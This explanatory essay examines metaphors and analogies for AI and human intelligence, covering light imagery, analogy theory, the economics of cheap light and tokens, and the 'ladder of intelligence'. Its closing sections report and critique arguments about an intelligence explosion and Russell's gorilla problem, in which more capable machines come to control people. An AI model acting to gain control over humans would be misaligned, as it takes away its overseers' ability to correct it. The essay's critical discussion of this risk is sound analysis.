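# Metaphors and analogies that compare AI with human intelligence

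## What kinds of comparison are made between AI and human intelligence?

People commonly describe artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with familiar things, especially the human mind. They call an AI system bright, or rank it above people on a scale of intelligence. They liken it to a student or an intern, or predict that it will replace office workers as the car replaced the horse. Such comparisons make an unfamiliar technology easier to discuss, but they also bring in assumptions that may go unstated and unchecked.

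The sentence "AI will soon be brighter than any of us" literally means that an AI system will soon perform better than every living person on tasks the speaker hasn't named. The word "brighter" also compares intelligence to light. Light varies in amount, so a listener may infer that intelligence is a single quantity too, and that a machine with more of it has more of everything that makes a person clever. Strong light also makes weak light hard to see, which suggests that people will hardly matter beside the machine, though the speaker may not intend any of this.

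A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in "a bright student". An analogy explicitly compares two cases in order to infer something about one from its likeness to the other. In both, the source is the familiar thing, such as light in "a bright student", and the target is the thing the speaker wants to describe, such as intelligence or AI. An implication is a conclusion about the target drawn from the source, whether or not the speaker intends it.

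### How metaphors carry implications

The best-known theory of how this happens is conceptual metaphor theory. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, argued that people understand most abstract things, including ideas and the mind, through more concrete ones. They cite everyday phrases as evidence. English speakers treat understanding as seeing when they praise an "insightful idea" or ask for "the whole picture", and they treat the mind as a machine when they complain of being "a little rusty". Each metaphor has implications, which Lakoff and Johnson call entailments. If time is money, as when a flat tyre "costs" someone an hour, and money is a limited resource, then time is a limited resource too.

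On their account, no single metaphor defines an abstract concept. Speaking of ideas as people, with births and parents, draws attention to how ideas come into existence and away from their commercial value. Speaking of them as goods for sale does the opposite. Both metaphors are useful, even though they are inconsistent with each other. The same should hold for intelligence, so the search for the one correct metaphor for AI looks unpromising.

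In *Metaphors We Live By*, Lakoff and Johnson point out that English speakers talk about more as up, but also about control, goodness and rationality as up, and that these metaphors have different origins in experience. More is up because a pile rises as people add to it, while control is up because the winner of a fight usually ends on top. A speaker who says that AI will stand "above" us could therefore mean that it will score higher, be better, or be in charge, and a higher score is not evidence that it will be in charge.

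### How analogies carry relations

The standard account of analogy is structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Her main example is the claim that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system. A listener pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. The listener then discards attributes, which are properties of a single object, such as the sun's yellow color. Relations, which link two or more objects, carry over, so the listener understands that the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun.

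Some relations stay behind too. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planet, yet only "heavier than" passes to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. For the sun (s) and a planet (p) the system is:

F = G · m_s · m_p / R² = m_p · a_p = m_s · a_s

Here F is the force of gravity, G is a constant, R is the distance between the two bodies, and m and a are their masses and accelerations. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and orbits the heavier one. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the first expression, and the rest of the reasoning holds. Neither set of equations includes temperature.

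Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has used an analogy of this kind to defend training AI on copyrighted text. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him asking whether it is fair use if he reads a set of textbooks and creates new knowledge. The reader corresponds to the AI model, the textbooks to its training data, and the new knowledge to its output. Nadella wants to carry over a legal relation, since readers do not infringe copyright by learning. Differences in attributes, such as a data centre's lack of eyes, do not weaken the analogy. A serious objection has to challenge the relation, for instance by pointing out that a developer copies the books to train on them and a reader does not. Mitchell objects that someone who thought of the model as a library could not make this argument.

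A well-structured analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes analogy as inductive, meaning that its conclusions are candidates and the reasoner still has to check that they do not contradict what is known about the target.

People do not always start from the comparison whose underlying relations match best. Psychologists have long disputed how much surface similarity determines which past cases come to mind. In a 2015 experiment that the encyclopedia reports, Trench and Minervino gave people scenarios analogous to popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. 70 per cent used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot produces fluent text in the first person, so this evidence suggests that its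 users are most likely to compare it to a human being, even if its workings have little in common with a person's.

### Order and distance

Many comparisons between minds also make a claim about quantity. Some only rank A above B, while others give the size of the gap, as in "A is twice B", which sounds similar but is a much stronger claim.

Suppose system A answers 80 questions correctly on a test of 100, and system B answers 40, so A's score is twice B's. The examiner then adds 100 easy questions, and both systems answer all of them correctly. The scores become 180 and 140. A still ranks above B, but the ratio of their scores has dropped from 2 to about 1.3, although neither system has changed. The ratio depends on which questions the examiner chooses.

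Rescaling preserves a ranking as long as larger numbers stay larger, but it preserves a ratio only if every number is multiplied by the same constant. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with equal units and a true zero. Hours have both, so one machine can literally work twice as fast as another. Degrees Celsius have equal units but no true zero, so a day of 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day of 10. Anyone who calls an AI "a thousand times smarter" than a person needs to specify a unit of intelligence and a zero point.

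Even a ranking is not always possible. If A translates better than B but B is better at arithmetic, neither ranks above the other overall until somebody decides how much each task counts.

### The main families of comparison

Six families of comparison recur in discussions of AI and human intelligence. Some of the examples below come from The Yale Review, where Mitchell quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (the layered programs, loosely modelled on brains, behind most current AI). Dodds's *AI transcends the metaphor* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who compares AI to an intern. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares it to a mirror, and the podcast Many Minds (2026) lists her book among its sources on AI metaphors. The comparison with flight is common and has no single author.

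| Family | Example | Implication | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | "That's an insightful idea" (Lakoff and Johnson's specimen of 1980, about people) | Intelligence is one quantity, and more of it shows more of the world | Which tasks the "brighter" party does better |
| Ladder or species | Hinton, 2023: AI will "be much more intelligent than us" | All minds have a place in one ranking | Different tasks can give different rankings |
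| Student or employee | Mollick, May 2023: billions of people "just got free interns" | AI takes instruction, needs checking and grows into the job | Skill at one task is a poorer guide to the next than it is with people |
| Displaced worker or animal | Hinton, 2016: "People should stop training radiologists now" | Whoever performs worse loses the job | The parts of the job outside the measured task |
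| Flying machine | Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings | A machine can get nature's result by other means | Flight has an agreed test; intelligence has none |
| Mirror | Vallor's *The AI Mirror*, under discussion on Many Minds in February 2026 | AI shows people their own writing and biases | Results that nobody had written down before |

These families of comparison overlap. Hinton's remark about radiologists is a literal forecast, but it belongs with the horse and the car because it relies on the same reasoning, that a worker is no longer needed once a machine performs better. A comparison can also present AI as a different species without placing it on the ladder. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist whom Mitchell quotes, wrote in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared". An alien is different in kind from people, and the comparison leaves open whether it is above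 them, below them or not on the same scale.

The writer Ted Chiang made a comparison related to the mirror when he called ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that keeps the gist but loses the exact words. He asked how much use such a copy could be to people who still had the original. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) replies that ChatGPT had 100 million users by the time Chiang wrote, so plenty of people had found a use for it. Compression may still be a fair description of what happens to the training text, but the conclusion about usefulness did not follow from it. By May 2023 Chiang was comparing AI to the management consultancy McKinsey instead.

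### Maas's catalogue and Mitchell's "AI-as-mind"

People compare AI with many things outside these six families. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI. He sorts them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (an animal, a successor), what they use it for (a judge, a substitute for labour) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Fewer than half compare AI to a person, a mind or a human role. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), a taxonomy of metaphors for generative AI, ranges from Swiss Army knives to digital gods.

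Maas focuses on law, where the choice of analogy can decide a case. Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the models collage tools that hold compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others answered that the models keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The output is a mash-up of protected work under the first analogy, while training may be fair use or fall outside copyright altogether under the second. Even definitions of AI can contain a comparison with people. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance.

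He holds that an analogy cannot strictly be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for a comparison as a whole, but it also implies ordinary claims about AI, some of which are false.

In her 2024 *Science* essay "The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence", Mitchell is more critical of one group of comparisons, which she calls "AI-as-mind" metaphors. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, summarises the essay in *AI … Minding Our Language*, a post that the National Education Policy Center republished. On Selwyn's account, these metaphors include the field's own technical terms, such as "neural networks" and "machine learning". Mitchell worries that people who presume a system thinks like a human become comfortable giving it human roles, rights and responsibilities, including in settings where a human being is essential.

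Metaphors can also influence researchers. Thinking of an AI model as an individual mind can make it seem natural to give it an IQ test. But as Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, the designers of these tests assumed that test-takers had not memorised large parts of the internet. The scores may therefore have no predictive value for a model, even if they do for people.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues offer the main alternative to comparing AI to a mind. They argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that the models belong with writing, markets and libraries, as means by which people use what other people know. Reviewing a book by Christopher Summerfield, Mitchell suggests a way to tell which comparison a writer is using, noting that it would be strange to say that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. The library comparison also leaves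 something out, since no library writes a new computer program on request. IGC Publishing's *the language of ai* (2025) objects that Mitchell's *Science* essay challenges the picture of AI as an individual mind in copyright disputes without proposing another framework for settling them. This limit applies to criticism of metaphors generally, which can remove a bad argument for a conclusion but leave the conclusion undecided.

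### Borrowed words in the field's own name

The comparison with minds is hard to avoid because the field's name contains it. Boucher (2021) observes in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* that even the term "AI" relies on a metaphor for a human quality. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, pushed for "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", which does not refer to a human quality. McCarthy's term appears in the title of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). The project was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

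The term "learning" also came from psychology. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Arthur Samuel with coining "machine learning" to describe what his checkers program did. The program recorded each position and whether it eventually led to a win or a loss, and used those records in later decisions.

In *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, West and Travis (1991) coined the term "paraphor" for a metaphor that people come to take literally through repetition, without the evidence to justify it. They warned that once people accept "a computer is a kind of mind" as fact, they also accept "computing is a kind of thinking" and "pattern matching is a kind of seeing" with little examination. They also noticed that people explain the mind as a computer and the computer as a mind. Neither explanation is then much support for the other. Kūlis, in *Lost in Translation*,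 objects that "intelligence" is a poor source for a metaphor because philosophers have never settled whether it means calculation alone or also includes emotion.

There are respectable defences of using the same words for minds and machines. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom West and Travis quote, wanted researchers to treat computation as a literal account of thought because a literal claim, unlike a loose likeness, rules things out. Mollick makes a more modest case in a 2024 passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. He says that he is speaking metaphorically when he writes that an AI "thinks" or "learns", and that he keeps doing so because people work with AI most easily when they treat it as an alien person.

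McCarthy proposed in 1979 that a mental word is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, a test West and Travis also quote. "Samuel's program learned from its losses" partly passes. An opponent can correctly infer that the program may choose differently next time, but would be wrong to expect it to explain its mistakes, as a human player might.

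## What does it imply to describe intelligence as light?

English speakers call clever people bright or brilliant and stupid people dim. These words extend the older, more general metaphor of understanding as seeing. Applied to AI, they suggest that intelligence is a single quantity and that it helps everyone in the room, as a lamp does, though an AI system may not help everyone.

### From seeing to shining

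*Master Metaphor List* (Lakoff, Espenson and Schwartz, 1991), a catalogue of everyday metaphors, breaks "understanding is seeing" into smaller correspondences. Things that help people see stand for things that help them understand, so a speaker can "shed more light" on an issue. A confused person is "in the dark" or "in a fog" because things that block the view stand for ignorance. A separate entry, "ideas are light sources", covers "What a bright idea!"

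Linguists class "knowing is seeing" as a primary metaphor, meaning one that grows out of two experiences that regularly occur together. A child who sees a cup, for example, also learns that the cup is there. But intelligent people do not literally emit light, as the linguist Karen Sullivan points out in *A tangled knot of target domains*, so English speakers must have reached "bright pupil" by extending the metaphor. Light lets people see, and seeing stands for knowing, so an idea that helps people know something metaphorically gives off light, as does a person who has such ideas.

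Describing intelligence as light leaves it unclear who benefits from the light. Allan (2003), in *An examination of metaphor from Old English to Present Day English*, suggests that being bright enables a person to see, and perhaps enables others to see as well. An AI system may do the first without the second. It might solve a physics problem but be unable to explain the answer to its users, while a weaker system that explains each step may teach them a good deal. Someone who says that AI is "brighter than us" could mean either kind of system.

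The metaphor also makes knowledge look more reliable than it is. Allan quotes the linguist Eve Sweetser, who argues that vision became the main source of words for thinking partly because two people standing in the same place generally see the same thing. Light reveals what is already there, but a language model can write a fluent account of a court case that never took place, and a reader who finds the account "illuminating" has learned something false. The *Master Metaphor List* has an expression closer to this problem, "She blinded me with claims of innocence", in which too much light stops a person from seeing.

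### How old the words are

Allan collected 1,075 English nouns and adjectives for clever and stupid people, going back to Old English. Of these, 157 relate to vision, including 34 (about 3 per cent of the whole collection) that concern light. She traces far more, 106, to the ancient root shared by "wit", "wise" and the Latin verb for "see".

The light words now used for intelligence are fairly recent. Allan dates "bright" in the sense of clever to 1741 and "dim" in the sense of stupid to 1892. *Conceptual metaphor as a basis of language change* (Barković, 2012) dates "brilliant" to 1779. Old English had its own light words for cleverness, most of them built on *gleaw*, but only one survived into later English, and it had disappeared by about 1300. Speakers seem to have lost most of the metaphor's old vocabulary and then made a new one, which suggests that the link between light and intelligence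 comes easily to them. In Allan's collection, light words always mean clever and dark words always mean stupid.

"Dull" meant "stupid" around 1200 and did not describe colours until the early fifteenth century, according to the dates Barković gives, although she groups it with "dim" under darkness. The word may have spread from slow minds to things that do not shine, rather than the other way round.

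"Bright" and "brilliant" also differ in degree. Barković cites Sullivan's observation that "bright" tends to go with "child" or "pupil", and "brilliant" with "engineer" or "scientist". Calling an AI system "bright" therefore praises it as a promising beginner, whereas "brilliant" suggests that it has already achieved something.

English speakers also have many other metaphors for the mind. George Lakoff's *Mapping the brain's metaphor circuitry* (2014) lists "brilliant" and "shed light on" under seeing, but it also lists metaphors of thinking as moving, handling objects and eating. Barković adds sharpness and speed. Calling a system "quick" implies that it saves time, while calling it "sharp" implies that it notices fine distinctions. A developer could demonstrate either quality without showing that the system is bright in general.

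### Sullivan's experiment

Sullivan tested whether people connect brightness with intelligence when nobody uses the word "bright". People also connect brightness with goodness, and intelligence is itself a good quality. To separate intelligence from goodness, she wrote four short stories, whose characters were clever and well-meaning, clever and evil, stupid and well-meaning, or stupid and evil.

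Seventy-seven undergraduates at an Australian university each read all four stories. After each story they looked at eight photographs of men's faces, four on a light grey background and four on a dark grey one. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely each man was to be one of the characters. Sullivan used 32 faces in all, so no student saw the same face twice. When she asked afterwards, none had noticed the two backgrounds.

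| Characters in the story | Mean rating, light background | Mean rating, dark background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever and good | 4.01 | 3.79 | +0.22 |
| Clever and evil | 4.35 | 4.42 | −0.07 |
| Stupid and good | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.03 |
| Stupid and evil | 3.91 | 4.10 | −0.19 |

If a light background makes a man look intelligent, it should raise the ratings for both clever stories and lower them for both stupid ones. For the clever villains, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. Overall, Sullivan found no significant effect on intelligence alone (p = .22). If the background made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this large about 22 per cent of the time. The effect on goodness alone was closer to significance (p = .07) but also missed the usual threshold of .05.

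Sullivan then noticed that the background had mattered most in the clever-and-good and stupid-and-evil stories, and compared only those two. This comparison did reach significance, with p = .05 when she analysed the ratings by student and p = .04 by face. She concludes that two metaphors with the same source can reinforce each other.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A researcher who picks the two largest differences after seeing the data is much more likely to get a low p-value by luck. The two stories also differ in both qualities, so goodness could explain the whole effect. The effect was also small. The background moved the ratings by 0.19 standard deviations in one story and 0.11 in the other.

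In *Judging a book by its cover (and its background)*, Sullivan (2015) showed people pictures of books. They rated open books as more likely to be works of genius when the background was bright, but the background had no effect on their ratings of closed books. She argues that the light metaphor matters only when people can access the source of the intelligence, as they can with an open book.

Neither experiment involved AI, but the possible overlap between cleverness and goodness matters for AI too. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the future would be "so bright that no one can do it justice", meaning that it would be good. A reader could easily confuse brighter machines with a brighter future, although a very capable system can also do a great deal of harm.

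### Lamp, sun, mirror and spark

People who describe AI as light can expect very different things from it, depending on the kind of light they have in mind.

Describing intelligence as light implies that machines will take over from people wherever both supply the same thing, as an electric lamp replaces candles in a household. The household welcomes the change because it wanted light, not candles in particular, and the lamp does the job better. Altman used a similar image when he wrote that nobody looks back at the past and wishes they were a lamplighter. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes his next claim, that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable, but objects that Altman is a multi-billionaire whose view of the world is very different from most people's experience.

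The analogy is also weak because the lamplighter tended the light rather than producing it. When electric lighting ended his job, he could still use his eyesight and judgement elsewhere. AI competes with some of the abilities that a displaced worker would take to the next job, so the lamplighter's case is reassuring only if enough of those abilities stay in demand.

Altman's essay also describes AI as something people will use. This fits the comparison with light, since people use lamps and do not usually see them as rivals or compare themselves with them. The blog post *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age* (2024) quotes a passage in which he expects each person to have a team of virtual experts and each child to have virtual tutors.

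Stars shine as brightly during the day as at night, but the sun makes the sky too bright for an observer to see them. If AI is like the sun, human abilities will survive and go unnoticed. A proofreader is no worse at spotting mistakes after an employer buys software that catches the same ones, although the employer may stop valuing the skill. The comparison with a lamp and a candle is different because someone has to blow a candle out. No prominent figure in the debate about AI seems to advocate the sun comparison, even though "outshine" is a common word for what machines will do to people.

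Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror, which has no light of its own. In her view, a system that returns patterns from human writing is not a second mind, just as a face in a mirror is not a second face. Comparing AI to the moon would make a similar point, though this comparison also seems to lack a well-known user. It would further imply that AI could never exceed the people whose work it learned from, because moonlight is fainter than the sunlight it comes from.

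A Scientific American article makes the same point without the mirror metaphor. According to the article, ChatGPT cannot evaluate arguments on its own and can only produce text similar to what people wrote when they evaluated arguments. Users' feedback and the labour of many hired workers then steer it towards the answers people prefer.

One way to test this is to give a model problems whose solutions nobody had written down when its developers trained it. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six new problems every year. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of that year's problems with written proofs, and the contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model had certainly studied thousands of older problems, as human contestants do, but it could not have been reflecting existing solutions to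 these. If "similar to what people wrote" is broad enough to include a correct proof of a new problem, it also describes most of what mathematicians publish.

If AI only reflects human intelligence, as the moon reflects sunlight, it should not be able to improve on what people already know. It has done so in at least one case. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test keeps the changes that work. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method, which dates from 1969, needs 49. A defender of the metaphor could fairly answer that the language model does not deserve all the credit, because the automatic test separated the rare improvement from a large number of useless suggestions. But the system as a whole still improved on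 the method its makers set out to beat, which it could not have done by only reflecting existing knowledge.

Vallor's comparison is stronger on two points that don't depend on whether a model can solve new problems. Models reproduce the prejudices in the text they learn from, and a model's fluent description of grief is not evidence that it has lost anyone.

The best-known use of the spark metaphor is in the title of a March 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. They gave an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a wide variety of tasks, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code. They concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. They also admitted that their approach was somewhat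 subjective and informal.

A spark may start a fire or go out, so the title was compatible with almost any future. But it did suggest that the important thing was already present and needed only fuel, meaning more data and computing power. Later models improved a great deal on the reasoning and planning mistakes that the paper describes, but only partly because of more data and computing power. From 2024, developers also changed the training method by rewarding models for reaching correct answers after long chains of intermediate steps.

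### Brightness depends on the eye

All of these images assume that one light is simply brighter than another. Physicists can measure the power of a light source in watts without mentioning people at all. To say how bright it is, they have to bring in the human eye. The quantity they use is luminous flux, in lumens (lm):

Φ = 683 lm/W × ∫ V(λ) P(λ) dλ

P(λ) is the power the source emits at each wavelength λ. V(λ) is a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how sensitive the average eye is to that wavelength in daylight. The integral multiplies power by weight at every wavelength and adds up the results.

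The weight reaches 1 for green light at 555 nanometres, so one watt of it gives 683 lumens. For red light at 650 nanometres the weight is 0.107, and one watt gives about 73 lumens. One watt of infrared gives almost no lumens, because people cannot see it. All three sources emit the same power, so the differences in brightness come entirely from the observer.

A change of weights can reverse a ranking. In daylight, a red lamp that emits one watt at 650 nanometres gives 73 lumens. A blue lamp that emits two watts at 450 nanometres, where the daylight weight is 0.038, gives 52 lumens, so the red lamp is brighter. In near-darkness, people see with different cells, which respond well to blue and hardly at all to red, so the blue lamp is more than a thousand times brighter.

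An overall score for intelligence is a weighted sum, like brightness in photometry. An ability with a weight of zero adds nothing to the score however strong it is, just as infrared adds nothing to brightness. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, yet few people would call it intelligent. Photometry's weights come from measurements of human eyes and an international body has agreed on them, whereas there are no agreed weights for intelligence.

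Lakoff and colleagues observe that, in everyday language, colour does not carry over from seeing to understanding. They suggest this is because particular colours neither help nor hinder vision. Photometry shows that colour does matter, since a watt of green light is far more useful to a reader than a watt of red. Colour would also have been a natural way to describe different kinds of intelligence. English speakers can say that one mind is brighter than another, but they have no familiar way to say that it is brighter in the green and dimmer in the red.

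### Cheap light and cheap intelligence

The history of the price of light offers a more precise analogy for AI. In a 1996 study, the economist William Nordhaus estimated what people had paid for light from ancient times to the 1990s. He burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp to measure how much light it gave. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 100-watt incandescent bulb emits in 40 minutes. An ordinary worker had to work for more than five hours to buy that much candlelight in 1800, but for less than a second to buy the same amount of light by 1992.

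Official statistics missed most of this fall because they tracked the prices of the candles, gas and electricity people bought for light, with too little adjustment for how much more light each new technology gave for the money.

AI companies sell their models' output by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average word. A token is like a unit of electricity, in that customers pay for it but want something else, such as a working program or a correct tax return. If an attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, and the customer keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost of a completed task is

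cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 5,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A new model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 100,000 per attempt because it reasons at length, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If checking is free, a completed task costs 25 cents with either model, even though the price per token has fallen by 80 per cent. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $5, a completed task costs $25.25 with the old model and $6.50 with the new one. Nearly all of that saving comes from the higher success rate.

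AI's price per token and its price per answer have diverged in a similar way. In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI compared models that reached the same score on a given test, and found that the price per token was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. But models that reason at length can use several times as many tokens as others to answer the same question, so a customer who switches to one may pay more per answer even as the price per token falls.

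The difference can also favour the customer. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on visual puzzles, estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model spent about $4,500 per puzzle in December 2024 to solve 88 per cent of them. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5 per cent at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 390 times less. Much of the saving came from generating less text, since the preview had made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. These puzzles are short, and a computer can check the answers. The example above suggests that costs fall much more slowly for work that a person has to check.

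In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the United States Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Altman borrowed the phrase in June 2025, when he wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was well within grasp. Utilities still meter electricity, partly because people use so much more of it. Use of light also grew as its price fell. The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000 lighting in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth of its price in 1800, while each person used about 6,500 times as much, which implies that spending per person roughly doubled. If the price of AI falls steeply, its customers could likewise end up with larger bills.

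The analogy is weakest in its implication that intelligence adds up as light does. A thousand candles give a thousand times as much usable light as one, but a thousand wrong proofs don't add up to a correct one. Many cheap attempts can replace a single good one only if there is a way to identify the right answer among them, such as the automatic test used for AlphaEvolve, and for many tasks checking the answers is still expensive.

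## Does intelligence form a ladder that AI is climbing past us?

People who expect AI to become more intelligent than any human often picture a ladder of minds, with insects near the bottom, then mice, apes and people, and machines climbing from below. It is doubtful that all minds fit into one ranking, but people who accept the ranking can draw two separate predictions from it. One is that machines will pass quickly through the human range, which runs from a human beginner to the best human. The other is that machines can go far beyond that range.

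### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things, with plants below animals and humans at the top. Later scholars called this ranking the *scala naturae* ("ladder of nature"), and medieval Christian writers extended it upwards through ranks of angels to God. The idea of many levels of mind above the human one is therefore much older than computers.

In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised the ladder's influence on their field in "Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology". Researchers tested fish, rats, cats and monkeys and arranged the results as if these showed the stages through which human intelligence had evolved. Hodos and Campbell objected that evolution branches. Monkeys and rats both descend from an earlier mammal that was neither, and both lineages have kept evolving since they separated.

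Ranking is still possible, just as a coach can rank cousins by running speed although none is another's ancestor. But an evolutionary tree gives no reason to expect a developing mind to pass through the rungs in order, and AI has no place in that tree at all. Language models could write a passable school essay before any robot could match a mouse at finding its way through undergrowth.

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the statistician I. J. Good based a forecast on the ranking. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

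His conclusion depends on how the improvements change in size. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows without limit. If every improvement is half as large as the one before, their total never exceeds twice the first one.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known modern version of the ladder comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams of a "scale of intelligence". The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's preferred scale has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left, with the two men almost touching, and continues far to the right. He argues that the two men belong close together because they have the same brain parts and differ only by small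 genetic adjustments, and that a chimpanzee could not tell which of them was the genius.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end for minds such as planet-sized computers. He admits that he took these from science fiction and that fiction is not evidence. His better argument, in the same essay, is that evolution adapted the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. People have to concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so a mind designed for research could plausibly do research much better than people can.

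The line in the diagram has no units. In the comments on the essay, Anna Salamon pointed out that it could measure either the effort needed to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. If it measures design effort, the two men are close together, because the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees took far longer to evolve than those between one person and another. Whether they are close in accomplishment is less clear, since neither the chimpanzee nor the village idiot has contributed anything to physics.

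Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He imagined a virus that killed enough of the cleverest people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, because universities would recruit and train people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's. If he is right, much of the apparent gap between a physicist and a restaurant manager comes from education and opportunity.

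Another commenter observed that mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Judging by shared brain parts would therefore place Einstein fairly close to the mouse as well as next to the village idiot.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a similar diagram in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a talk the following year, he said that researchers would work for many years to build an AI as clever as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and that a few moments later the AI would be beyond Edward Witten, a leading physicist. He compared AI to a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station".

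Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, drew intelligence as a staircase in 2015, with animals on the lower steps, people part of the way up and many more steps above. He argued that a machine only two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. He wrote that a chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but can never understand that people built it.

Depicting intelligence as a staircase instead of a line suggests differences in kind rather than degree. Some readers object that a machine can only ever be faster than a person, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can. This is correct in principle, but a calculation that would take a person longer than the age of the universe is out of reach in practice, so the effect for people is the same as if the difference were one of kind.

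### Gorillas and goldfish

Comparisons with other species usually concern power as well as ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described what he calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage, and today the survival of gorillas depends on what people decide. Russell worries that people could come to depend on more intelligent machines in the same way.

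In his analogy, the more intelligent party controls the less intelligent one. But individual intelligence may not have given humans this control. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, and human power over gorillas depends on weapons, farming, large populations and knowledge accumulated over many generations. An AI system might gain similar advantages, since its developers can copy it and train it on what people have written, but a high score on a reasoning test would not show that it had them.

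Gorillas also could not influence what humans would want. AI developers can at least try to choose what their systems aim for, and Russell devotes much of his book to how they could do it. The gorilla problem is therefore a reasonable warning about what may happen if they fail, but it provides little evidence about how likely they are to fail.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has said that an artificial superintelligence would be 10,000 times smarter than people and compared the gap to the one between people and goldfish. The number is unclear without a unit. It might be a ratio of neurons, since people have about 86 billion, which is about 8,600 times as many as the roughly 10 million in a small fish such as the zebrafish. But an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, and few people would call it three times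 as intelligent.

The choice of animal also affects what the listener expects. People keep goldfish in bowls and feed them, while gorillas lose their forests to farms and mines. The size of the intelligence gap doesn't determine either outcome.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these versions, the argument for a fast and very long climb has four steps:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
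2. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore small compared with the distance from a mouse or a chimpanzee to the village idiot.
3. Once AI reaches the level of the village idiot, it will therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards.
4. The scale continues far beyond Einstein, so AI has plenty of room to keep improving.

The fourth step is independent of the others. AI could take a century to cross the human range and then go far beyond it, or cross it in a week and improve little after that. Evidence of a slow crossing therefore counts against the claim about speed, but not against the claim about room above the human range.

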